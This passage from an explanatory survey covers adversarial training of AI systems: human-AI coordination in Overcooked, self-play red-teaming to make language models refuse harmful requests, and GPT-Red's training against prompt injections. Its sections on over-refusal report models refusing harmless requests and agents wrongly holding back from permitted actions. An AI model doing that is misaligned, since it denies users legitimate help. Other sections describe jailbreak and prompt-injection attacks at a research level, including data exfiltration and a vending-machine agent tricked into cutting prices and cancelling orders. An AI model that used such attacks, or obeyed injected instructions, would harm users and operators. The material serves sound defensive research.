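DORA played as if the other players would act like copies of itself, which is a different error from playing as if they were hostile. An example adapted from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference. An agent goes left or right, and then a person chooses the agent's score. The choice is between 1 and 8 points if the agent went left, and between 3 and 7 if it went right. An opponent wants the agent's score to be low, while a partner shares the score and wants it to be high.

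| The person | Agent's average if it goes left | Agent's average if it goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent who never errs | 1 | 3 |
| Opponent who always errs | 8 | 7 |
| Partner who never errs | 8 | 7 |
| Partner who errs half the time | 4.5 | 5 |
| Partner who always errs | 1 | 3 |

An agent that expects a perfect opponent goes right, which guarantees at least 3 points. If the opponent errs, the agent gets 7 instead. An agent that expects a perfect partner goes left for 8 points, but if the partner errs, the agent gets 1, the worst outcome in the game.

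Treating a partner as an enemy is also an error, but a milder one here. It loses 1 point with a perfect partner and gains points when the partner errs more than a third of the time. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, treating the responder as an enemy gave the proposer no guidance.

A policy that relies on its partner acting like a copy of itself can fail even when the partner makes no mistakes. In Overcooked, for example, two skilled cooks will collide if one insists on walking clockwise around the kitchen and the other counterclockwise.

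### Self-play agents in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested these ideas in a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns 20 points for the team. They built five small kitchens. Some are so cramped that the cooks get in each other's way, and in one neither cook can serve a soup alone.

For each kitchen they recorded about 16 games between people, split the recordings in half, and trained an imitation policy on each half. One served as a training partner and the other as a simulated person for testing. They then compared three main kinds of agent:

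- One trained by self-play.
- One trained in a population of agents, in which copies of the best regularly replaced the worst.
- One trained with the first imitation policy as its partner, after some initial self-play.

The self-play and population agents scored very highly when paired with themselves. They did much worse with the simulated person, and struggled to match even a plain imitation policy. The agent trained with a human model did clearly better. Some loss was unavoidable, because a slower partner lowers the best possible score. But an agent trained directly with the simulated person scored much higher than the self-play agents did.

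The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because people adapt. In the cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even with a person standing in the way, and people learned to move aside. The simulated person could not learn to do this. The human model was also inaccurate in two of the kitchens, so the agent trained with it still had wrong expectations of people there.

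The self-play agents failed because of conventions they had formed with themselves. In one kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, and waited for the person to deliver the soup from it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone moving in the same direction for a given task, and kept bumping into people until the person gave way. The agent trained with a human model used both pots and usually adapted to the direction in which the person carried onions.

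A program that planned nearly perfect teamwork made the other error of assuming its partner was optimal. Its plans relied on the partner moving efficiently, so its score collapsed with the slower simulated person. Giving the planner an exact model of that person fixed the problem. With the slightly different model from the other half of the recordings, the planner got stuck in loops and, as in the patrol experiments, could do even worse than with no model of people.

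### More varied partners

These results did not show whether an agent needs human data or just more varied training. An imitation policy acts less predictably than a self-play partner, so it exposes the agent to more situations during training. Carroll and colleagues thought this variety was unlikely to explain the results, because population training had not helped. But a population that keeps replacing its worst members with copies of its best may not contain much variety. Carroll and colleagues also suggested training one agent on many different kitchens, which might force it to learn to cooperate in more general ways.

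Later researchers tried *fictitious co-play*, which trains several self-play agents from different random starting points, keeps early and half-trained versions of each, and then trains a new agent to work with all of them. The new agent trains with partners of different habits and skill levels, but not with people. Other methods reward the partners for being different from each other. In 2025, a separate project found that a single self-play agent trained across many generated kitchens also worked better with new people.

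Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained partners by self-play across many generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of six partners. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent with them, again across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which depends partly on what its partner does.

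A simpler task shows why varying only the partners or only the layouts in training may not be enough. Two agents score only if they go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained on a fixed layout failed when the goals were in new places, even if they had trained with varied partners. A self-play agent trained on many layouts handled the new places, but when its partner was also new, it scored only about half as much as the combined method.

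73 participants each played with six kinds of agent, in random order, in two of Carroll's kitchens. The agent trained with both kinds of variety scored significantly higher than each of the others in both kitchens. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

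One of the two was the ring-shaped kitchen where self-play agents had kept colliding with people. Zhang and colleagues found that some training partners there preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise, so an agent that always went in one direction would have done badly in training. The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, because such a partner was likely to help fill that pot. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to finish filling another pot, so that at least one soup would cook.

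Its success probably has causes besides more varied partners. By the researchers' own measure, its partners differed from each other no more than those used in fictitious co-play, and less than those of another rival method. Training across kitchens and predicting the next moment may have contributed more. In tests between agents, removing the prediction task clearly lowered the scores.

None of the six agents had trained on human games, so the experiment doesn't show whether varied simulated partners work better than a model of human play. In Overcooked, people may also understand most sensible ways of sharing the work, even ones they would not have chosen. Diplomacy has many more possible conventions, and the two separately trained DORAs show how much those conventions can differ. A developer who relied only on varied partners in Diplomacy would have to hope that some of them happened to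 play by human conventions.

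## Language models trained to refuse harmful requests

Most chatbot users cooperate with the model, but a few want something dangerous and will disguise their requests to get it. Several research groups have trained models to refuse such requests by having them practise against an *automated red-teamer*, a program that searches for inputs that make another model misbehave. This training lowers the *attack success rate*, here the share of attacks that get a harmful answer, even for some attacks the model never practised against. It has helped less against attackers who use several messages. Some versions of the training also caused *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

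### One model on both sides

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, which trains one language model to play both attacker and defender. A round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a request from a dataset in which half the requests are harmful and half are harmless.
2. As the attacker, the model rewrites the request. It disguises a harmful request and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
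3. As the defender, the model sees only the rewritten request and responds to it.
4. A separate model, the judge, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal.
5. The defender's reward depends on these verdicts, and the attacker receives the opposite reward.

Half of the requests skip the second step, so the defender also trains on plain requests. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes. The attacker gets a small extra reward for not changing whether a request is harmful.

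The defender's reward has one part for harm and one for refusal. The table sets the size of both to 1 for illustration.

| Request | Response | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 |
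| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A defender trained only on harmful requests could earn the maximum reward by refusing everything. Adding plain harmless requests would only partly solve this, because the defender could still learn to refuse anything that looked disguised. The attacker therefore rewrites harmless requests too, so the defender has to work out what the user is really asking for.

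The rewards also determine how likely harm must be before the defender should refuse. Suppose the defender estimates the chance that a request is harmful as p. Refusing earns 2p on average and answering earns 2 − 4p, so refusing is better when p is above one third. Without the refusal reward, refusing would always earn 1 and answering would earn 1 − 2p, so the best policy would refuse whenever there was any chance of harm.

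### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified version of this game, in which an unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. They prove that if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

The proof uses the minimax guarantee, with refusal as the safe fallback, and works by contradiction. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average to −1, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender could average at least 0 by refusing everything. It would gain by switching, so the two policies were not in equilibrium.

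The proof treats the response to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model answers some prompt well half the time, scoring 1, and harmfully the other half, scoring −1, for an average of 0. If the equilibrium attacker already holds the model to an average of 0 with other prompts, it gains nothing by switching to this one, so the weakness can survive in equilibrium. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the guarantee as safety only on average. The paper uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible even to prompts the attacker never sends. This rules out such weaknesses in theory, but a model trains only on the prompts it receives.

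A model that refuses every request can also satisfy the theorem. If the attacker always sends a request for which no response scores above 0, and the defender always refuses, neither can do better by changing strategy. The theorem therefore guarantees safety but not helpfulness, which depends on the choice of training requests.

The theorem also depends on three assumptions:

- **A plain refusal never scores below zero.** In the actual game, refusing a harmless request scores the harm reward minus the refusal reward, so the assumption holds if the harm reward is at least as large. But if the two are equal, as in the table, a harmful answer to a harmless request also scores 0, and a score of 0 no longer means that the response was safe. The theorem fits the actual rewards only when the harm reward is strictly larger.
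- **The judge is right.** "Safe" in the theorem means that the judge rated the response as safe. Liu and colleagues checked their results with other judges that had played no part in training, and these also found fewer successful attacks. The choice of judge still matters. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained a similar defender with a judge that compares pairs of responses. When the judge scored responses one at a time instead, attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. They suspect that models can exploit single scores more easily.
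- **Training reaches equilibrium.** By the end of training, the judge rated almost all of the defender's responses to its own attacker as harmless. Other attackers still succeeded often, so training had not reached equilibrium.

The simulated attacker also has fewer options than a real one. It sends one message per game, while a real user can continue the conversation, and an outsider can hide instructions in documents or web pages that the model reads.

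### Fixed requests, adaptive attackers and unfamiliar attacks

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with a defender trained on a fixed set of requests. Both also trained on ordinary conversations. The next table gives attack success rates on two collections of ready-made attacks, WildJailbreak and DAN. The training requests also came from WildJailbreak, but from a different part than the test uses. People wrote the attacks in DAN.

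| Model | WildJailbreak: before | Fixed requests | Self-RedTeam | DAN: before | Fixed requests | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 51.7% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-RedTeam did better than training on fixed requests on WildJailbreak with all four models, but no better on DAN with any of them. The fixed requests appear to have been undisguised, so part of the gain on WildJailbreak may come from practising on disguised requests, whether or not the attacker adapts.

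Two other groups tested the effect of adaptation more directly by freezing the attacker while they trained the defender. Paulus and colleagues froze an attacker that had learned only to write in the right format, and attack success rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN. Wen and colleagues froze an attacker that had already learned to attack, and attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the defender also refused more harmless requests. An adaptive attacker may therefore help mainly by improving the balance between safety and helpfulness, at least compared with a competent frozen one.

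Liu and colleagues then attacked their models with three programs that were not used in training. PAIR and AutoDAN attack with a single message, and X-Teaming attacks over a conversation.

| Model | PAIR: before | After | AutoDAN: before | After | X-Teaming: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% | 14.8% | 51.8% | 45.2% | 88% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% | 18.5% | 55.5% | 33.6% | 88% | 80% |
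| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% | 10.8% | 17.0% | 10.5% | 76% | 66% |

Training halved PAIR's success rate against the 14B model but lowered X-Teaming's by only ten percentage points. The X-Teaming test used 50 harmful requests, so that drop amounts to five requests and could be due to chance. The 3B model's improvement is too large to be due to chance.

Two other groups found smaller gains when they attacked the Qwen2.5-7B version that Liu and colleagues had released. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 37.2% in Paulus and colleagues' test, and X-Teaming's fell from 94.9% to 89.9% in Wen and colleagues' test. Both groups were promoting their own methods and used somewhat different test settings, but their results suggest that the original figures are optimistic.

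Paulus and colleagues' own defender cut PAIR's success rate to 7.2%. They argue that a zero-sum game gives the attacker the wrong goal, because it can win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker instead earns a reward when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The attacker and defender are also separate models. As in the Generals.io program, the researchers keep a running average of each model's parameters and use the averaged models to generate the practice conversations. The averaging mattered at least as much as the other changes. Without it, attack success on HarmBench was 19.9% instead of 4.7%.

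Their defender did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, a type of attack that the training attacker was not meant to produce. GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against their defender and 23.4% of the time against Self-RedTeam.

### How strong the attacker should be

In the robot experiments, an adversary at full strength from the start often prevented any learning. With language models, the attacker tends to be too weak instead, because refusing a clumsy attack is easier than inventing a good one. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that when attacker and defender both started untrained, the defender soon dominated and had little left to learn from, so they trained the attacker alone first.

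They also trained the same 7B defender against attackers of two sizes:

| | No adversarial training | 7B attacker | 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| Attack success, DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |

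Training against the stronger attacker made the defender safer, but the defender also refused more harmless requests. Using the stronger attacker made little difference on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is because their attackers converged on a narrow range of approaches, which left the defender unprepared for others.

An attacker trained against a changing defender is less likely to rely on one tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. In Self-RedTeam, where the defender changes during training, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

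### Refusing harmless requests

A model that over-refuses treats ordinary users as attackers. This can happen even if half of its training requests are harmless, because far fewer than half of real requests are harmful. Suppose a phrase is four times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. In training, a request with that phrase has an 80% chance of being harmful, well above the one-third threshold for refusing. If only one real request in a hundred is harmful, the chance falls to about 4%, and the same rewards favour answering.

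Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest has 250 such requests, written by hand and similar to "How do I kill a Linux process?" WildJailbreak includes harmless requests rewritten to resemble attacks. The table gives the share of each set that several models answered.

| Model and training | XSTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before (Liu and colleagues) | 92.4% | 98.4% |
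| – Self-RedTeam | 94.8% | 90.8% |
| – Latent adversarial training | 0.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before (Liu and colleagues) | 94.8% | 99.2% |
| – Self-RedTeam | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| – Latent adversarial training | 55.2% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before (Wen and colleagues) | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| – Trained on plain harmful requests, no attacker | 99.6% | 49.6% |
| – MAGIC, with an adaptive attacker | 94.5% | 96.8% |

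The most extreme result comes from *latent adversarial training*, in which the adversary changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, instead of the user's words. For each harmful request, the adversary finds a change of limited size that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible, and the model trains to refuse despite it. Users can't change activations, so this adversary, like the one that pushed on a robot's foot, has a power that real opponents lack.

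The method gave the best protection in Liu and colleagues' comparison. It reduced the attack success rate on DAN to 1% for Llama, compared with 21% for Self-RedTeam. But the model answered only 0.4% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 92.4%.

This does not show that latent adversarial training always causes over-refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used it on the earlier Llama 3 8B, which still answered 99.8% of harmless requests after training. They had GPT-4 write these requests in the style of their harmful ones, and they counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. Liu and colleagues think the method is sensitive to details such as which layers the adversary changes.

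A model can also do well on one of the two tests and badly on the other. The Llama model that refused nearly every XSTest question still answered 82% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Wen and colleagues' model, trained only on plain harmful requests, answered almost all of XSTest but only half of the disguised harmless requests. A developer who used only one test could have missed one of these problems.

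### What restores the balance

The most consistent remedy is to include harmless requests in training and reward the model for answering them. Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and the methods of Paulus et al. and Bullwinkel et al. all do this. Latent adversarial training can be combined with either training on harmless conversations or a penalty for responding to them differently from the original model. Sheshadri et al. generally got better results with the penalty, which works like the one that kept Diplodocus close to human play.

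Rewarding a model for answering is not enough to keep it useful. Self-RedTeam's judge checks only that a response is harmless and is not a refusal, so a useless answer to a harmless question gets the full reward. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained without ordinary conversations, its win rate against a reference model in a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With them, the win rate was 38.1%, but attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 37.2% of the time, compared with 27.2% without them.

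Reasoning before responding had mixed effects. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama by self-play without reasoning, it answered only 53% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 85% when it could reason first. Reasoning made little difference for their Qwen2.5-7B model. When Wen and colleagues required a Qwen2.5-7B defender to reason, the share of XSTest questions it answered fell from 94.5% to 70.0%.

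### Over-refusal in deployed models

Those experiments used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tested 19 models, nearly all of them leading systems of the time, on the same 141 requests for help with designing proteins. A third of the requests concerned ordinary human proteins, a third proteins from dangerous microbes, and a third toxins or the most tightly controlled organisms. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The model with the highest rate must have refused at least 83% of the requests about ordinary human proteins, even if it refused all of the others.

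A refusal rate alone does not show whether a model refuses the right requests. Weidener and colleagues also scored how well each model separated risky requests from benign ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a model that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest requests. *BioTIER* (2026), another biology benchmark, also separates requests that models should refuse from those they should permit.

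We cannot tell from these figures how much over-refusal adversarial training causes. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that the refusals came from the service around the model rather than the model itself. A commercial chatbot can therefore over-refuse because of a separate filter, even if its training struck a good balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

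Models working as agents also err towards caution. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether they go ahead with an action or hold back. Across 30 model configurations, they wrongly held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, and wrongly acted in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. About half of the scenarios were designed to catch excessive caution, so models probably make that error less often in everyday work.

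### Human attackers in 2024 and automated ones since

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) is the best direct comparison of human and automated attackers. Experienced red-teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which used latent adversarial training. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people tried separately for at most 30 minutes each. They could talk to the model but had no access to its internals.

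Against three of the defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks, which counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. Against the fourth, a closed system called Cygnet, people succeeded with 70.4% of requests, while its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than one of the other defences but did worse against people, so automated tests can rank defences in the wrong order.

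Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a simple comparison between people and programs. The automated attacks could send only one message, while more than 90% of the successful human attacks took several. Human attackers also cost far more than automated attacks.

Automated attackers can now hold conversations too. In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues' best attacker succeeded with about 90% of harmful requests against GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, when it could send up to five messages, and with 79% when it could send only one. The five-message version succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three smaller models it had not trained against. None of these four models had the kind of extra defence that Li and colleagues tested. But X-Teaming got past MAGIC's adversarially trained defender on 85.4% of requests when it needed only one success in ten attempts. Developers can therefore find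 many multi-message weaknesses without hiring people, but these experiments included no human attackers, so they don't show what people would find that the programs miss.

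## Language-model agents trained against hidden instructions

A language-model *agent* reads web pages, emails and files and takes actions for its user, such as running code or placing orders. In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user plants text where the agent will read it, to divert the agent from the user's task. The user usually never sees this text. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the task, because an agent that stopped work at every suspicious sentence would be safe but not very useful.

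In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a language model trained by self-play to write prompt injections, and GPT-5.6, a model trained to resist them. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written against earlier models. This is limited evidence of how well it resists human attackers, because none of those people were attacking GPT-5.6. Some newer attacks got past it. When other researchers adapted their attacks to a dozen published defences, most of the defences failed.

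### How GPT-Red trains

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training loop in which the attacker and several defenders learn at the same time. A round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks an ordinary task, such as researching a question on the web, and one of the defenders to carry it out.
2. It picks a place in the task's material where an outsider could plausibly write, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the agent send private data to an outside address.
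3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises the draft. These trials don't count towards the result.
4. GPT-Red submits a final attack. If the attack breaks the rules, GPT-Red earns nothing.
5. The defender meets the final attack partway through its task and carries on from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reached its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
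7. The training algorithm updates both models.

Neither side succeeds if the defender resists the attack but abandons its task, so the game is not zero-sum, unlike the one in Self-RedTeam. The defender has to complete its task because, if it only had to resist attacks, it could learn to stop reading anything written by strangers.

The rules limit GPT-Red to roughly what a real outsider could do. It can change a single tool result, such as one search result or one email, or a small set of unimportant files. It can't change trusted files, such as the one containing a user's standing instructions for the agent. Some rounds also restrict the attack's length or format. When GPT-Red replaces an image, the new image must keep the facts that the user's task depends on. Otherwise the defender could fail the task even if it resisted the attack, and would learn as little as a robot facing an adversary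 that is too strong.

In other ways GPT-Red has more information than most outsiders would. It usually receives the user's latest message, and often the probability the defender assigned to each word of its response. Lisý and Bowling similarly gave their poker attacker the program's action probabilities.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent commercial models, making it by far the largest case of adversarial training for language models described here.

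### Why it trains against several defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, because training gave it no incentive to find others once one always worked. Wallace and colleagues therefore added more defenders, including some that were very robust to particular kinds of attack, so that the attacker had to probe each one for its own weaknesses. This reverses the roles in population training, using varied opponents to improve the attacker rather than the defender.

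They checked the effect by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then testing the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other defenders, so the attacker had been tailoring them to each defender.

One test of whether training was going in circles paired attackers from different stages of a training run with defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, old and new, so training was not just going in circles. Attackers trained against a fixed defender improved against that defender but did worse against others.

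A learning attacker also produced better defenders, at least against *direct* injections, in which the user tries to override the instructions of the company that runs the service. *Indirect* injections arrive in third-party material. Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with training against frozen models that were only instructed to attack. Self-play improved the defender faster and left it more robust, even when the frozen attackers could test and revise their drafts. But because the frozen attackers had not been trained to attack, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a skilled attacker from the benefit of one that keeps adapting.

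### Training and testing GPT-5.6

GPT-Red trained in self-play against models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, which had not been one of its self-play opponents. Weaker precursors of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for earlier models, so the sequence resembles the repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go.

To test whether the resistance would extend beyond the training attacks, Wallace and colleagues kept back three kinds of material:

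- **The stronger attacks.** They measured how often each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against a defender. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half, and they tested it on the stronger half.
- **One dataset from each area.** For web search, for instance, GPT-5.6 trained on some collections of tasks and not on another.
- **All of agentic coding.** In these tasks, an agent works on a software project with extensive access to tools. GPT-5.6 saw no injection attacks of this kind in training.

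The researchers also ran two tests based on a public attack competition. In one, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the competition's scenarios, which it had not trained on. In the other, they replayed attacks that people had written during the competition.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Resisted more than 50% of attacks in each set, and up to 89% |
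| New attacks by GPT-Red on the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Replayed human attacks from the competition | Resisted all of them, apart from one case that the grader had scored wrongly |

The first two rows seem inconsistent because they cover different attacks. The held-out sets consist largely of attacks that had already worked on other models, while the second row counts every attempt GPT-Red made, including the weak ones. Errors in the test labels also made a perfect score impossible on some sets.

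The held-out results are good evidence that GPT-5.6's training generalized. Training on weak attacks made the model more resistant to strong ones, and training outside coding made it more resistant in coding. But it scored just above 50% on one set, so almost half of the attacks in that set still counted as successes.

The second test is the most demanding of the three, because GPT-Red could try its drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them. Wallace and colleagues show that, with the same number of tries, an attacker that learned from each failure succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. The exercise also left out the extra safeguards around the model in OpenAI's products, so it probably overstates how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

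GPT-Red adapted only within each exercise, though, and did not train further against GPT-5.6. In Go, the attacker that lost every game to a repaired KataGo began winning again after more training. The equivalent test would be to train GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 and then have it attack again.

### What replayed attacks show about people

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks for a share of $40,000 in prizes. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

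Participants could see how the agent responded and try again, so their attacks were adaptive at the time. They also had more information than a real outsider would, since they knew the whole conversation up to the attack and the exact action they had to cause.

After the competition, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against the 13 models and two others. The next table compares the most and least robust models in the competition with Gemini 3 Pro, which people did not attack.

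| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded in the competition | Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | Share of replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 16% |

A low success rate for replayed attacks doesn't guarantee that a model will resist people who can adapt to it. Replayed attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 only 2.5% of the time, but people who could adapt broke it in more than a third of the scenarios, over about 12,000 attempts. The 2.5% includes attacks that people had developed on Opus 4.5 itself. Without those, the rate would be below 2%, judging by how often such attacks worked a second time.

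GPT-5.6 did better than Opus 4.5 in replay, so it is probably more resistant to the kinds of attack people were using in late 2025. Three things make its perfect score less impressive:

- Attacks are unreliable even against the model they were written for. Many failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model, so some failures on a new model say nothing about its training.
- Most models in the competition, including OpenAI's, had their step-by-step reasoning turned off, while GPT-5.6 used a high level of reasoning. Reasoning seems to help a little. Replayed attacks succeeded 35% of the time against the model Kimi K2 without it and 30% with it.
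- The replayed set may have lacked the best attacks. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas those that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. The organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI may therefore not have had the attacks that beat Opus 4.5.

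GPT-5.6 is also newer and more capable than the models in the competition, so its robustness may not have come from GPT-Red at all. But Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31) between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack, and it could easily be due to chance. Models with similar scores differed widely in robustness. Training methods therefore seem to matter more than general ability, which supports OpenAI's explanation.

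GPT-Red may now be a harder test than a crowd of human attackers. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against the earlier GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. The comparison is biased towards GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 was added only for the last part of the competition and people made fewer attempts against it than against the other models. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Within scenarios like these, though, GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 is better evidence of robustness than the results from replayed human attacks.

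### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attacks can outperform old ones by a much wider margin than they did against Opus 4.5. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and harmful requests. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests with fixed sets of old attacks or weak automated ones. When Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defence, using plenty of compute, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

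The attackers included search programs, a language model trained by reinforcement learning and more than 500 people in an online competition. Two of the defences changed only how the model's input was arranged. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while an adaptive search program succeeded more than 95% of the time. People found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. In the human part of the study, participants broke every scenario, while the fixed attacks broke none.

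Nasr and colleagues conclude that none of the 12 defences is robust, including three that trained the model on examples of attacks, as OpenAI did. Several defences that looked nearly perfect on old attacks turned out to give almost no protection, which is strong evidence against relying on replayed attacks. The study is not direct evidence against GPT-5.6, because that model did not exist yet and the three defences took their examples from hand-written rules and optimisation programs. GPT-Red's attacks are more varied and came out of a contest with defenders that were also improving.

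Keeping a system private may not stop an adaptive attacker either. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attack the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, get the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. People had similarly attacked private Go programs after learning the attack on a public one.

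### Newer attacks and newer models

Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, also tested GPT-5.6 with 1,810 more recent attacks from outside OpenAI, selected from rounds held in early 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of GPT-5.6, and for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after more training of the same kind. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports GPT-Red's figures for Sol from an August update.

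| Attack success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks by GPT-Red, per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 resisted all the replayed attacks from 2025, but some attacks from early 2026 succeeded. These were probably replays too, since the latest came from April, three months before OpenAI announced GPT-5.6's results. Someone attacking GPT-5.6 directly would probably succeed more often.

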